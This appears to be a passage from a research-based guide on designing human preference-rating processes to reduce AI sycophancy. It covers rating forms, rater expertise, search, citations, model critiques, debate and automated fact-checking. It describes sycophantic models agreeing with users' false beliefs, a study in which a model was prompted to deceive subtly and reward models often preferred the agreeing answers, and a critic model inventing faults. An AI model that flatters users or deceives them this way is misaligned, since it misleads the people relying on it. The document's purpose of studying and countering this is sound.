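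Separate questions help only if raters answer them independently. Hosking and colleagues included some answers that a model had written for a different request. Raters correctly marked these as irrelevant, but they also found more factual errors in them, despite instructions to judge facts regardless of the request. A bad first impression seems to have affected the other judgements. If the same thing happens with tone, a rater who finds answer B fussy may also trust its facts less. Checking for errors also costs more, and the team paid 60 pence per pair for it, compared with 30 pence for overall scores.

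Once there are separate scores, the developer needs a rule for combining them. Suppose a rater who knows that antibiotics don't work on flu scores answer A at 1 for truth and 5 for tone, and answer B at 5 for truth and 2 for tone. With equal weights, B wins by 3.5 to 3. If truth counts for 40% and tone for 60%, A wins by 3.4 to 3.2. A wins whenever the weight on truth is below about 43%, so a developer could easily choose weights that favour A without noticing.

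A fixed order avoids this because raters judge truth before tone, so B wins. But a strict order can make a much better answer lose over a trivial error. Wang and colleagues use the example of a question about who won the 2024 European football championship. One answer names the right winner but gets the date and city wrong, while the other gets the date and city right but names the wrong winner. Raters were to prefer the first because the user wanted to know the winner. A fixed order therefore needs a rule about which errors are serious enough to decide the comparison.

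The order of the questions may matter too. The second group in the Hosking study checked each answer for errors and also gave it an overall score. For almost every kind of error, their overall scores followed the errors more closely than the first group's did. The team concluded that looking for errors first influences the overall judgement, which is what a truth-first form is meant to do. But the closer match could also have arisen because the same people gave the second group's scores and marked the errors, so anyone who disliked an answer could have marked it down on both. A better test would be whether checking first brings overall scores closer to errors found by experts.

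The average scores also suggest that checking for errors in general isn't the same as putting truth first. Among the five sources of answers, Falcon 40B scored highest with the group that gave only overall scores (3.79, to 3.76 for MPT 30B). With the group that checked for errors first, MPT led by 3.77 to 3.66. Yet raters had found slightly more factual errors in MPT's answers, while Falcon's were more often irrelevant or misrepresented the request. The differences are small and may be due to chance, but a rater given a long list of errors to check can easily focus on something other than the facts.

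Bad choices are easier to spot when raters explain them in writing. Wang and colleagues searched the explanations for preferences in HelpSteer3 for keywords and found words about correctness in 49%, rising to 62% on science and technical subjects, and words about length in 31%. A developer could run the same search on false-premise prompts, where a reason that mentions only warmth would be a warning sign. But people don't always know why they prefer something, and may write down a respectable reason instead. It is harder to fake a quotation of the false sentence than an explanation.

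A rater who can't judge the facts but has to choose will probably fall back on tone. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend a penalty-free "cannot judge" option and suggest tracking how often raters use it. HelpSteer3 had an option for "neither response is valid", but this is for two bad answers and doesn't help a rater who is unsure about a good one. If raters often choose "cannot judge" on one subject, the developer should send those items to people who know the subject. Deleting them would remove many of the prompts on which users are most likely to be wrong.

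Finally, the instructions should mention agreement, flattery and confidence by name. It's safer to tell raters to give no credit for agreement or disagreement in itself, and to treat wrongly correcting a true claim as just as bad as endorsing a false one. Telling them to reward corrections could teach the model to contradict people who are right.

### A short rating form

The following form is an untested draft that puts these choices together. It begins with a standing note to the rater: *Give no credit for agreeing with the user or for disagreeing. Confident wording and praise for the user are not evidence that an answer is true.*

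1. Read only the user's message. If it states or implies something that you can check, write it down and mark it true, partly true, false or cannot tell. Look it up if you aren't certain.
2. Read both answers. Quote any false statement. Note whether an answer leaves a false belief uncorrected or wrongly disputes something true.
3. Score each answer's reasoning from 1 to 5. Do its reasons support its conclusion?
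4. Score each answer's tone from 1 to 5.
5. Choose the better answer. If one has a more serious fault in step 2, choose the other. A fault is serious if it could change what the user does, or what they believe about the main point of the question. If this doesn't settle it, go by reasoning, then usefulness, then tone. If you couldn't establish the facts, choose "cannot tell".
6. Write one sentence saying what decided your choice.

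As in the audit, the rater judges the user's claim before reading the answers. For the flu pair, the rater writes "antibiotics will clear flu" and marks it false. In step 2, they quote the sentence where A agrees with the claim. A may well get 5 for tone and B only 3, but the rater decides between the answers before comparing their tone scores.

With the form, raters also catch the less obvious answer from earlier, which only explains how to take the antibiotics. Step 2 covers uncorrected beliefs as well as false statements, and the user's belief that antibiotics work on flu could lead them to take a drug that won't help. If the user had correctly written that antibiotics don't work on flu, raters would use the same step to mark down an answer that disputed it.

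Whether the verdict changes depends on why the rater would otherwise have chosen A:

| Rater | Asked "Which is more helpful?" | Using the form |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the facts but likes the warmer answer | A | B |
| Doesn't know whether antibiotics work on flu | Probably A, because it sounds kind and certain | B after looking it up, otherwise "cannot tell" |
| Firmly believes that antibiotics cure flu | A | A, with the false belief written down in step 1 |

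In the earlier example, 60 of 100 raters chose A, which gave it a score advantage of 0.41. Suppose 25 of those 60 knew the facts but liked the warmer answer, 15 had no idea, and 20 believed that antibiotics cure flu. If everyone follows the form, the 25 switch to B and the 15 choose "cannot tell", so A gets 20 votes and B gets 65. The best-fitting score difference is now 1.18 in B's favour. If all 60 had believed that antibiotics cure flu, the form would not have changed the result. But it would still have produced 60 written statements of that false belief, which a developer can find and check much more easily than unexplained votes.

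### When a confident answer hides its errors

The calculation assumes that raters who look for errors find them. A second experiment by Hosking and colleagues suggests that raters often miss them, especially when an answer is worded confidently.

The team gave several models hidden style instructions. One was to answer cautiously and uncertainly, as if unfamiliar with the topic, and another was to answer authoritatively and persuasively. Two more varied the complexity of the language. Crowdworkers then checked 1,500 answers for errors without seeing these instructions. Because a change of style might also change the real number of errors, the researchers themselves checked a sample of 300 answers for each kind of error. The table shows the share of answers with a factual error, excluding refusals.

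| Style of answer | Crowdworkers found an error | Researchers found an error |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No style instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowdworkers marked errors about a fifth as often as the researchers did in ordinary answers, and less than a tenth as often in assertive ones. The team had told them to check facts using Wikipedia or Google, so vague instructions don't explain the gap. Carelessness doesn't either, because raters in the first experiment, which had similar recruitment and attention checks, gave the lower score to an answer written for another request more than 97% of the time. It is much easier to notice that an answer is about the wrong subject than that a plausible sentence is false.

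A truth-first rule depends even more on how raters rank the answers' accuracy than on how many errors they miss. Crowdworkers thought the assertive answers were the most accurate, while the researchers found them the least accurate. Suppose a rater compares an assertive answer with a cautious one under the rule that an answer with a factual error loses to one without. If errors in the two answers are independent, the assertive answer wins 77% of the comparisons that this rule decides under the crowdworkers' figures, but only 30% under the researchers'. Telling raters to put truth first would therefore have made the labels worse, because they would have chosen the answer that seemed true to them.

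The experiment relied on the researchers' own labels, which are an imperfect standard, and the researchers knew what they were investigating. The cautious answers tended to be shorter, so they contained fewer claims that could be wrong. The tasks were summaries, product descriptions and how-to questions, not arguments with a mistaken user. Sycophantic answers aren't always assertive, and a correction can be more assertive than an agreement. The result applies most directly to pairs like the one about flu, where the agreeing answer sounds certain.

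The Hosking study suggests that developers could make both answers in a pair equally confident, so that raters can't judge by confidence instead of checking. Asking raters to list the main factual claims before judging any of them might also help, although the study didn't test this.

### Instructions that reward agreement

Instructions can also make the problem worse. Bhattacharjee and colleagues showed this with AI judges that followed written grading criteria in place of human raters. They started with about 3,600 values that appear in real conversations with AI, such as empathy and courtesy, and chose 20 that seemed likely to make a judge favour sycophancy. A Claude model then wrote grading criteria for each value, in response to a request that didn't mention sycophancy.

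Some criteria nevertheless defined the value as agreement. The supportiveness criteria rewarded answers that validate the user's views and penalised answers that challenge them. The social harmony criteria rewarded avoiding corrections "even when the user is factually wrong". The team also wrote an opposite set of criteria for each value, which for supportiveness rewarded honest criticism and penalised false encouragement.

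They then trained copies of Llama 3.2 3B, a small chat model, for 1,000 steps, each with a different set of criteria. A separate grader measured how often each copy agreed with users when it shouldn't have. The average rate was 39.88% with the criteria that emphasised a value and 36.93% with the opposite criteria, a difference of 2.95 percentage points. The rate was higher with the emphasising criteria for all 20 values, and the difference was largest for supportiveness, at almost 6 points. The average difference was still growing when training stopped, up from 1.66 points at step 500.

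The team had picked values that were likely to cause trouble, so we can't use these numbers to estimate how often ordinary instructions backfire. When they repeated the experiment with 20 values chosen at random, some increased inappropriate agreement and others reduced it. Emphasising intellectual objectivity, for instance, reduced it. For that value, the judge had instructions to reward answers that correct factual errors directly, so the experiment gives some evidence for truth-first wording as well as a reason to be careful with supportive wording.

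But the benefit was small. A copy trained with neutral criteria agreed inappropriately 37.89% of the time. The 20 sets of opposite criteria, many of which explicitly called for corrections, lowered this by an average of about 1 percentage point. A larger model or longer training might show a bigger effect. Human raters may also respond differently, since they can ignore an instruction that seems absurd and have their own ideas of what "supportive" means.

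A developer can still use the experiment to check the instructions. For each quality the instructions mention, they should ask what would earn a high score when the user is wrong. "Be supportive" might become "acknowledge the user's worry, and correct any mistake that affects what they should do". The new wording lets a rater reward the kindness in answer B without treating the correction as unkind.

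### Testing new wording on the same pairs

The evidence about how instructions affect human raters is indirect. Hosking and colleagues compared people doing different tasks, and the Meta experiment used AI judges. Comparing existing datasets can also mislead, because ratings may differ even when the guidelines are similar. In HelpSteer3, one contractor collected preferences for general, scientific and coding prompts, and another collected them for multilingual prompts. The guidelines were largely the same, but the first contractor's raters mostly gave firm preferences, while the second's gave ratings that clustered around a tie. Wang and colleagues suggest that the contractors may have trained raters differently, or that the multilingual prompts may have been easier.

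A developer can get more direct evidence by running a small trial before the main collection. This would be the randomised comparison described in the previous section, testing the old instructions against the new ones on mixed pairs for which the developer already knows the facts. If raters choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time under the old instructions, each group needs to make about 385 judgements for an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 50% at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a fall to 55% takes about 1,530 judgements per group. Both figures treat the judgements as independent, so the trial needs more judgements if each rater judges many pairs or many raters judge the same few. At a dollar per comparison, the low end of Lambert's estimate, the smaller trial would cost about $770.

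Repeating some items would show whether the new wording also makes raters more consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5 to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 others in between, and collecting at least 15 to 20 repeats per person. In their example, this adds $250 to a $5,000 project. Consistency alone isn't enough, because a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "comforting" will choose answer A every time.

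The trial also needs pairs in which the user is right and one answer wrongly corrects them. If the new instructions reduce agreement with false claims from 60% to 50% and with true claims from 90% to 80%, raters probably just favour disagreement more than before.

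## Choosing raters and giving them the means to check

Better instructions can't change the vote of a rater who firmly believes that antibiotics cure flu. The developer has to pick raters who don't share the belief or give those who do a way to find out that it is wrong.

### Should the person who asked also judge?

Shapira and colleagues conjecture that ratings favour agreement most when people judge answers to their own prompts, because they share the prompts' misconceptions. Suppose, for illustration, that answer A agrees that antibiotics cure flu and answer B corrects this. 90% of people who hold the belief prefer A, and so do 30% of people who know better, because they like its warmth. If the people who wrote the prompts judge the answers, A wins 90% of the time. If strangers judge them and 20% of the strangers hold the belief, A wins 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 30% = 42% of the time, and the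 best-fitting score difference moves from 2.20 in A's favour to 0.32 in B's favour. But if 80% of the strangers hold the belief, A still wins 78% of the time. With these win rates, strangers favour the correction only if fewer than a third of them share the misconception. Having strangers judge the answers therefore helps more when the misconception is rarer.

No published study seems to have tested the conjecture yet. The closest evidence is the audit by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, which covered Arena voters, who ask their own questions, and HH-RLHF crowdworkers, who only imagined asking them. In Arena, the agreement gap was larger in high-stakes conversations than in low-stakes ones (16.3 points versus 7.8), but in HH-RLHF it was smaller (2.9 versus 12.5). Perhaps people with a real problem want to hear that they are right, while people playing a part become more careful. However, these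 figures cover both true and false claims, and the datasets differ in too many other ways to isolate the effect of the rater's role.

The conjecture also assumes that authors mean what they write. A paid writer who deliberately plants a false premise knows it is false, and may be the best person to judge the answers. Developers who commission such prompts should ask the writer to record the error and the correct fact. When users ask sincere questions, someone else is better placed to judge the answers, perhaps with a note from the user about what they wanted to know.

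A direct test would be fairly cheap. People would write questions about things that matter to them and then judge pairs of answers. Strangers would say whether they believed the claim in each prompt and then judge the same pairs. If strangers who share the belief favour agreement as much as the question writers do, the belief explains the bias. If the question writers favour it more, being the user matters too.

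### What independent raters did with 266 misconceptions

Raters can also get things wrong when they have no connection to the prompt. In 2023, Sharma and colleagues tested this with 266 misconceptions. About 75 came from the TruthfulQA benchmark and about 50 from Maintenance Phase, a podcast about health and diet myths. GPT-4 generated the rest, and one of the researchers checked them using web search and GPT-4.

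The team sorted the misconceptions into eight levels of difficulty by the probability Claude 2 assigned to each being true. "Vaccines are dangerous" was in the easiest level, and "a tangent to a curve touches the curve at exactly one point" was in the hardest. Claude 2 assigned 76% of the misconceptions a probability below 1%, so most of the levels differ only in how close that probability was to zero.

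In each prompt, a user stated a misconception and asked for a comment. The team then needed one answer that agreed convincingly and one that explained the error:

1. For the agreeing answer, they told a chat model to deceive the reader subtly, drew 4,096 attempts, and kept the one that a reward model scored highest.
2. For the correcting answer, they told the same model to write a paragraph refuting the misconception. They describe no similar selection for this answer.
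3. Five crowdworkers judged each pair, which gave 1,330 judgements. The team asked them only which answer was better, and told them not to check facts elsewhere.

The raters usually preferred the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The falsehood they saw was unusually persuasive because the team had chosen the best of thousands to test how raters would cope with a highly capable but sycophantic model. The team concluded that feedback from non-experts may not be enough to eliminate sycophancy.

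The team also scored the answers with the reward model behind Claude 2. The agreeing answer scored higher than a bare correction, such as "I don't think that's right", for 95% of the misconceptions. An explained correction usually scored higher than the agreeing answer, but at the hardest level the agreeing answer scored higher 45% of the time. Each level has only about 33 misconceptions, so the margin of error on that figure is about 17 percentage points either way.

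The 95% figure compares a persuasive paragraph with a single dismissive sentence, so it may reflect the effort put into each answer as much as its truth. It is still a useful warning for anyone assembling pairs, because if the correcting answers are curt and the agreeing ones are thorough, raters who choose the more thorough answer will also be choosing the one that agrees.

In a related test, the reward model had to pick the best of 4,096 answers from the model instructed to deceive. Some of these answers refuted the misconception anyway. A perfect judge would have found a truthful answer for about three quarters of the hardest misconceptions, but the Claude 2 reward model picked one for only about a quarter.

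The difficulty scale probably exaggerates the problem, because some of the "misconceptions" are at least partly defensible, such as the claim that vegan diets can prevent chronic disease. The team acknowledges that a few may be true. Claude 2's own belief set the difficulty level, so such claims tend to end up among the hardest, and some raters who chose the agreeing answer on them may have had good reasons. The raters also had no instruction to put truth first and no means of checking, so they could probably have done better under other conditions.

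### Specialists and the right to skip

Specialists are less likely to fall for a plausible falsehood in their own field, but they cost more. Many projects therefore use general raters and let them skip whatever they can't judge. Google's contractors worked this way for a time when they evaluated answers from its chat model, Gemini. The guidance, as quoted by Android Authority, was to skip a task if they lacked critical expertise, for example in coding or maths.

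In December 2024, TechCrunch reported from internal documents that GlobalLogic, the outsourcing company that employed the raters, had changed its instructions and now told them to "not skip prompts that require specialized domain knowledge". According to Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*, raters were to judge the parts they understood and add a note that they didn't know the area. They could still skip prompts with harmful content or a lot of missing information. Google replied that its raters do many kinds of work across its products. The reports don't establish that these ratings trained a reward model, or that the change made Gemini less accurate.

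The rule makes some sense if the developer wants to know whether an answer is clear and well laid out. It works badly for mixed pairs, because a rater who knows no medicine and judges only "the parts they understand" is judging tone, and will choose A. The note can prevent this only if the developer keeps it with the label and excludes such votes from any comparison that depends on facts.

Fraizer (2025) describes one of the first 25 "super raters" at GlobalLogic, who had spent almost a decade working in elementary schools. Slashdot's *Hundreds of Google AI Workers Were Fired Amid Fight Over Working Conditions*, summarising a September 2025 Wired investigation, adds that super raters needed a master's degree or a PhD and were typically writers, teachers and people from creative fields. These qualifications are good for judging prose, but a doctorate in literature doesn't help a rater check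 an answer about antibiotics. Developers should match raters to subjects, not just set a minimum level of education. The Wired documents also suggest that GlobalLogic was using the ratings to train an automatic rater. If so, the automatic rater could learn the human raters' misconceptions as well as their good judgement. It is unclear whether the rule against skipping still applies.

To estimate the cost of each policy, suppose a general rater knows the subject in 60 of 100 mixed pairs and picks the correct answer in 90% of those. In the other 40, the rater goes by tone and is right 35% of the time. A general rater costs $1 per pair, a specialist costs $10 per pair and is right 90% of the time, and skipping a pair is free.

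| Policy | Pairs labelled | Correct labels | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| General raters judge everything | 100 | 68 | $100 |
| General raters skip, and the developer drops those pairs | 60 | 54 | $60 |
| General raters skip, and specialists judge those pairs | 100 | 90 | $460 |
| Specialists judge everything | 100 | 90 | $1,000 |

Under the first policy, the overall figure is 68%, but on the 40 unfamiliar pairs raters prefer the agreeing answer to the true one 65% of the time. The second policy removes those bad labels, but also removes all the training data on the unfamiliar subjects. Passing the skipped pairs to specialists gives the same accuracy as using specialists for every pair, at less than half the cost.

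That calculation assumes that raters can tell when they don't know the answer. A rater who has never thought about whether antibiotics treat flu may skip the pair, but one who is sure that they do has no reason to skip it. In *Label Over Logic?* (Nahar, Tripto and colleagues, 2026), 505 people rated the logic of news comments and their confidence in each rating. Half of the comments contained a fallacy, such as treating tradition as evidence, but participants were about equally confident whether or not there was one. Comparing chatbot answers is a different task, but the result suggests that doubt is an unreliable sign of error.

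A developer should test raters on each subject with gold questions, and not rely only on raters to skip pairs they can't judge. The gold questions should include common misconceptions, since a rater may know a subject well and still believe a popular myth. The developer should also pay raters for skipped pairs and make sure supervisors don't count skips against them, because otherwise raters have a reason to guess.

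### Time to read and time to check

Raters need enough time to read both answers. In *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), de Langis, Walker and colleagues recorded how raters use that time. They blurred the text of 1,000 HH-RLHF pairs so that raters had to move the mouse over each part to read it. The 300 participants judged ten pairs each, and three people judged each pair. The average pair had an 84-word prompt and answers totalling 272 words.

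Raters often decided before reaching the end. They skipped few words at the start of an answer and more as it went on, especially in the answer they rejected. On average, they skipped about 22 words of the rejected answer and 16 of the chosen one. In 54% of cases they went back to something they had already read. They returned to the chosen answer 38% of the time, the prompt 26% and the rejected answer 25%.

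This matters for corrections because a polite answer may not get to the correction until late. Suppose answer B opens with two sentences of sympathy, discusses rest and fluids, and mentions only at the end that antibiotics don't work on viruses. A rater who has already settled on A may never read that sentence, and could also miss a serious error near the end of A. De Langis and colleagues suggest asking comprehension questions about the later part of each answer. The rating form in the previous section should have a similar effect. It also helps raters who don't go back to the prompt, because it starts with the user's claim.

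Extra reading time may not improve judgements by itself. In one study, pairs of raters who disagreed read slightly more slowly (338 milliseconds per word) than pairs who agreed (315). Raters who went back and forth between the two answers also disagreed more often. The most likely explanation is that difficult comparisons slow raters down and make them disagree more. But raters who reread part of the text agreed more often, so rereading may help. However, the study measured agreement, not accuracy.

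The mouse interface may have changed how people read, and some pilot participants complained that it slowed them down. But raters using an ordinary interface probably have no stronger reason to finish an answer they have already rejected, especially if they are in a hurry. Futurism's *AI Grunt Work*, summarising a Guardian report, describes Google's contracted raters as working under tight deadlines with rapidly changing guidelines.

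Checking a claim takes longer than reading it. At a third of a second per word, a rater reads an average pair of answers in about a minute and a half. If looking up the main claim takes another three minutes, the job takes three times as long. A developer who pays per pair and doesn't raise the price is in effect asking raters to check facts for free.

### Letting raters search

A rater with access to search can look up whether antibiotics work on viruses before choosing an answer. Sharma and colleagues deliberately did not allow this, so their result is a baseline for raters without help. Rerunning the same pairs with search allowed would show how much search helps.

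The Hosking study in the previous section is a reason not to expect too much from giving raters the means to check. Its raters missed most factual errors even though they were told to look things up. A rater who finds an answer convincing may see no need to check it.

Suppose raters choose the true answer 60% of the time unaided and 90% of the time after a proper search. If they search for only 40% of pairs, they will choose the true answer 72% of the time overall (0.4 × 90% + 0.6 × 60%). To get closer to 90%, the developer has to make the search part of the task, for example by asking raters to paste in the passage that settled the question. This also gives the developer a record of the sources raters rely on.

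Search can also lead a rater to the wrong conclusion. A rater who searches for "antibiotics for flu recovery" may find pages about treating bacterial complications of flu and take them as support for answer A. A neutral query, such as "do antibiotics work against the flu virus", is safer. Popular misconceptions are even harder to check, because many websites repeat them. One of the hardest claims in the Sharma list was that learning music helps boost your thinking, and a rater could probably find dozens of articles that state it as fact. For such claims, raters need either a list of preferred sources or a fact that somebody has already established, an option the next section covers.

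### Citations as help and as decoration

Including citations in answers should make checking quicker, because raters don't have to find sources themselves. But raters may treat the citations as a sign of quality without reading the sources.

In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) studied which citation features are associated with an answer being preferred. They used two sets of scientific questions: SciArena, with 12,249 comparisons by 102 researchers, and ResearchQA, with 169 usable comparisons by people who had a PhD or were studying for one. Their regression estimates how much an answer's chance of winning changes when its lead over the other answer on one feature grows by one standard deviation, holding the other features constant.

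| Feature of the answer | SciArena, change in points | ResearchQA, change in points |
|---|---|---|
| More varied sources | +1.8 | +11.7 |
| More citations in total | −3.5 | −6.5 |
| More mismatches between the text and the reference list | Not measured | −10.1 |
| Greater length | −1.2 (could be chance) | +21.4 |
| More content that the other answer lacks | +4.2 | No clear effect |

The idea that raters simply reward more citations is therefore wrong for these experts. They preferred fewer citations spread over more sources. Hou and colleagues measure variety with Shannon entropy:

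variety = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

Here p₁ is the share of an answer's citations that go to the first source, p₂ the share that go to the second, and so on. An answer with four citations has a variety of 0 if they all go to one health website, and 2 if they go to four different websites.

Varied sources can be a good sign, because independent sources may confirm one another, but an answer can score just as well by citing four irrelevant pages. A rater can see how varied the sources are, and whether the reference list matches the text, without opening any of them. The raters in both datasets had access to the cited sources, but we can't tell from their votes whether they opened them. The study is correlational, so it doesn't establish that citations changed anyone's vote. Hou and colleagues still warn that even experts can judge citations lazily, and they recommend clear criteria and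 tools that show raters the relevant passage.

In the flu pair, answer A might cite a page on a reputable website explaining that antibiotics treat bacterial pneumonia. The link works, but the page doesn't support the claim that antibiotics cure flu. If the form displays the cited passage beside the claim, a rater can mark whether the passage supports the claim, contradicts it or doesn't address it. If checking every citation is too expensive, a developer could have raters check only the citations for the claim that decides the pair.

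AI judges have a similar weakness. When Hou and colleagues scrambled the words in the titles of an answer's references, or changed the publication years, four AI judges became about 6 to 20 points less likely to prefer that answer. The drop was only 2 to 4 points when they swapped the links so that titles led to the wrong pages. The judges couldn't open the sources, so they had to rely mostly on how the references looked. A developer who uses AI to help raters check citations should give the AI access to the sources as well.

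### Critiques written by a model

A developer can have a model point out possible errors to raters. The model quotes the statement in each answer that is most likely to be false and explains what may be wrong with it. The rater checks the objection, then chooses between the answers. This should help raters catch errors they would otherwise overlook, because checking one suspect statement per answer is easier than checking every sentence.

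Sharma and colleagues list help for raters among the possible remedies for sycophancy. They didn't test it, but their data gives some reason to think it could work. When they asked Claude 2 directly whether each misconception was true, it gave 84% of them a probability below 5%. A 2023 chat model could therefore have flagged most of these errors for the raters, and current models have far more knowledge.

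In the same data, raters tended to struggle with the misconceptions that Claude 2 was also more likely to get wrong. The difficulty levels were based on the probability Claude 2 gave to each misconception being true, and raters became less reliable as that probability rose. If this holds for newer models and harder subjects, critiques will be least reliable on the items where raters most need them.

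A wrong critique can make raters less accurate because they may trust it over their own judgement. Suppose raters are right 60% of the time unaided, 85% with a correct critique and 20% with a wrong one. If the critic is right about 80% of pairs, raters who see its critiques are right 0.8 × 85% + 0.2 × 20% = 72% of the time. If the critic is right about only half, they are right 52.5% of the time, which is worse than unaided.

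In general, critiques help if

(share of critiques that are right × gain from a right one) > (share that are wrong × loss from a wrong one)

If a correct critique raises raters' accuracy by 25 points and a wrong one lowers it by 40, the critic has to be right more than 61.5% of the time to improve accuracy overall. A developer should work this out separately for each subject, since a good average could hide a critic that is excellent on medicine but poor on local history. Even when critiques raise accuracy, raters who all follow the same critic will make the same mistakes, so adding raters gives less protection against error.

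The developer can measure the gain and the loss by running a trial with known answers and including some deliberately wrong critiques. The developer should tell raters beforehand that some of the critiques are wrong, and should keep the trial's labels out of the training data. The trial needs about 240 judgements with critiques and 240 without to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 60% to 72% at the usual 5% significance level.

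A critique's label may also affect how carefully raters read it. In the experiment on news comments, Nahar and colleagues randomly told participants that humans, AI or both had written the comments. People rated the logic of fallacious comments at about 3.4 out of 5 when the label named a human author, with or without AI assistance. The average was between 2.4 and 2.6 when the label named AI, with or without human assistance, or when there was no label. Comments without fallacies got similar ratings under every label. People who saw the human-author labels also spent about three minutes less on the task. This suggests that presenting a model's critique as a colleague's opinion, besides being dishonest, would make raters less critical of it.

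As a precaution, the developer can ask raters to choose an answer before seeing the critique, then check who changed their mind and whether they were right to. The developer can also have the model criticise both answers, so that the presence of a critique doesn't identify the bad one. The model then needs to be able to report that it found nothing serious. Otherwise it may invent a fault in the better answer to match the real one in the worse answer.

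### Debate between models

In a debate, two models defend opposite answers and attack each other's arguments, and the rater judges which is right. Lies should be harder to defend than the truth when an opponent can expose them. The rater then only has to decide the narrower point on which the two sides disagree, without needing to know the whole subject.

For the flu pair, one model might argue that doctors sometimes prescribe antibiotics to people with flu. The other could reply that those antibiotics treat bacterial infections that develop alongside the flu, such as some cases of pneumonia, and have no effect on the flu virus. The rater then has a much narrower question to check than which answer is better.

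Sharma and colleagues also list debate as a possible remedy. In their misconception experiment, raters saw a persuasive case for the falsehood and one for the truth, as in a debate, but neither side replied to the other. Raters became less reliable on harder misconceptions, so hearing both sides isn't always enough, and any advantage of debate has to come from the replies.

Replies give raters more to read. Two rounds of 100 words from each side would lengthen an average pair of answers in the de Langis study from 272 words to 672. Raters who already skip the ends of answers could easily miss the last reply, which may be the one that exposes the lie. Putting each reply directly beneath the claim it disputes would help.

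The other danger is that raters choose the better debater. If one model sounds certain and the other admits the limits of the evidence, a rater who equates confidence with accuracy will side with the first. Debate also works only if the rater can follow the decisive argument. Most raters can follow "Antibiotics kill bacteria, and flu is a virus", but in a dispute over the statistics of a drug trial, a rater without specialist training may still rely on style. A developer can test for both problems by running debates on questions with known answers and having the stronger debater defend the false answer in half of them. If raters are right much less often in that half, they are probably rewarding skill in argument.

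## Checking answers against known facts

With search, critiques and debate, the rater still makes the final judgment. A developer who already knows that antibiotics don't work on flu can compare each answer with that fact, which works even if every rater believes that they do. But somebody has to establish the fact first, and the comparison can go wrong.

### From an answer to a verdict

Automatic checkers for long answers mostly follow the same steps. FActScore (2023) used them to check biographies, SAFE (2024) added web search, and VeriScore (2024) left out statements that nobody can verify.

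1. Split the answer into separate claims.
2. Set aside the claims that have no checkable truth, such as good wishes and opinions.
3. Compare each remaining claim with a reference answer or a retrieved source, and mark it supported, contradicted or not found.
4. Combine the marks into a verdict on the answer.

Suppose answer A reads, "Good thinking! Antibiotics will clear your flu. Drink plenty of water." The checker sets aside the compliment and marks the claim about antibiotics as contradicted and the advice to drink water as supported.

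Models are good at splitting answers into claims. For *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two of the researchers read 410 claims that a model had extracted from 15 answers. Only one misstated the original, though 13 made no sense on their own. A claim such as "it will clear it in days" can't be checked without knowing what each "it" refers to. Earlier work cited in *ElementCheck* (2026) found that how finely the model splits an answer also matters. "Antibiotics will clear your flu within two weeks" is one false claim. Splitting it into "antibiotics will clear your flu" and "your flu will clear within two weeks" produces one false claim and one that is probably true.

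For a false-premise prompt, the most useful reference is a short verdict on the user's claim, with a source and a date. One reference covers every answer to the prompt, and a developer can reuse the valid and invalid labels from the audit described earlier. Having people check whole answers is much more expensive. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate of $4 for a long answer, or $8 for a pair.

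FActScore reports the share of an answer's claims that the source supports, which is a poor way to decide a mixed pair. If answer A makes ten claims and only the one about antibiotics is false, it scores 90%. If answer B makes five claims and gets only a minor date wrong, it scores 80% and loses. The checker should therefore compare the two answers' claims about the premise, and use the overall share only if both get the premise right.

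### What to do with the verdict

| Use | What happens with the flu pair | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Show it to the rater | The rater sees the fact before choosing | The rater may ignore it |
| Flip the label | B becomes the preferred answer | A wrong verdict creates a wrong label |
| Drop the pair | Training uses neither answer | The model loses an example of correcting a user |
| Add a correctness reward | B earns extra points during training | Somebody has to choose how many |
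| Give the reward model the facts | It scores A with the fact alongside | It may learn to ignore the fact |

In *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026) started with about 80,000 public preference pairs and used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to mark each answer as factual or not. If only the rejected answer was marked factual, they swapped the pair's labels. They also added answers with invented errors and gave extra weight to pairs in which only one answer was factual.

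They then trained seven small open models directly on the pairs. Ordinary preference training raised the share of answers with noticeable factual errors in five of the seven. The new method did better than ordinary training in all seven, and better than no training in six. In Qwen3-8B, the error share was 42% before training, 30% after ordinary training and 8% with the new method. GPT-4o-mini also graded these results, so part of the gain could come from the models learning its quirks. However, another model improved from 50% to 58.5% on multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, where the right answers are fixed.

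The method works poorly when two answers contain different errors. Each answer gets a single mark, and if both contain an error, the rater's choice stands. An answer that is wrong about antibiotics can therefore still beat one that is wrong about a date.

A developer without references might try to find the bad labels statistically. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) reduces the weight of a label when the model's own predictions strongly contradict it, and reverses the label when the contradiction is strong enough. In the paper's test on data with 10 to 30% of its labels reversed, the trained model did no worse as that share grew.

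They also proved a limit on how reliably any test can tell whether a single label has been reversed. If the true score difference between two answers is d, and a label is equally likely to be sound or reversed, even the best possible test misjudges the label with probability 1 / (1 + e^|d|). For a difference of 0.41, that is 40%, only slightly better than the 50% from tossing a coin. Shared misconceptions are a bigger problem, because this kind of method looks for labels that don't fit the general pattern. If 60 of 100 raters think antibiotics cure flu, the 40 correct votes for B are the ones that don't fit, so finding out that the majority is wrong takes outside information.

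A **correctness reward** leaves the raters' choices alone and gives accurate answers extra points when the chat model trains. In the flu example, the raters' votes put A ahead by 0.41. If B gets one extra point for being correct, it leads by 0.59. With β at 1 and 30% of answers agreeing at the start, training then lowers that share to 19% instead of raising it to 39%. But if 90% of raters had preferred A, its lead would be 2.20, and one point wouldn't put B ahead. A veto, which gives the lowest possible score to any answer that fails the check, avoids this problem, but a single false alarm then rules out a good answer.

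In *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF*, Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt to give the reward model facts to check answers against. Their chat model answered questions about images but sometimes described things that weren't in the picture, and the reward model often didn't detect these errors. So they gave the reward model extra information about each picture, such as human-written captions. They also deducted points for length and for wrong answers to questions with a known answer.

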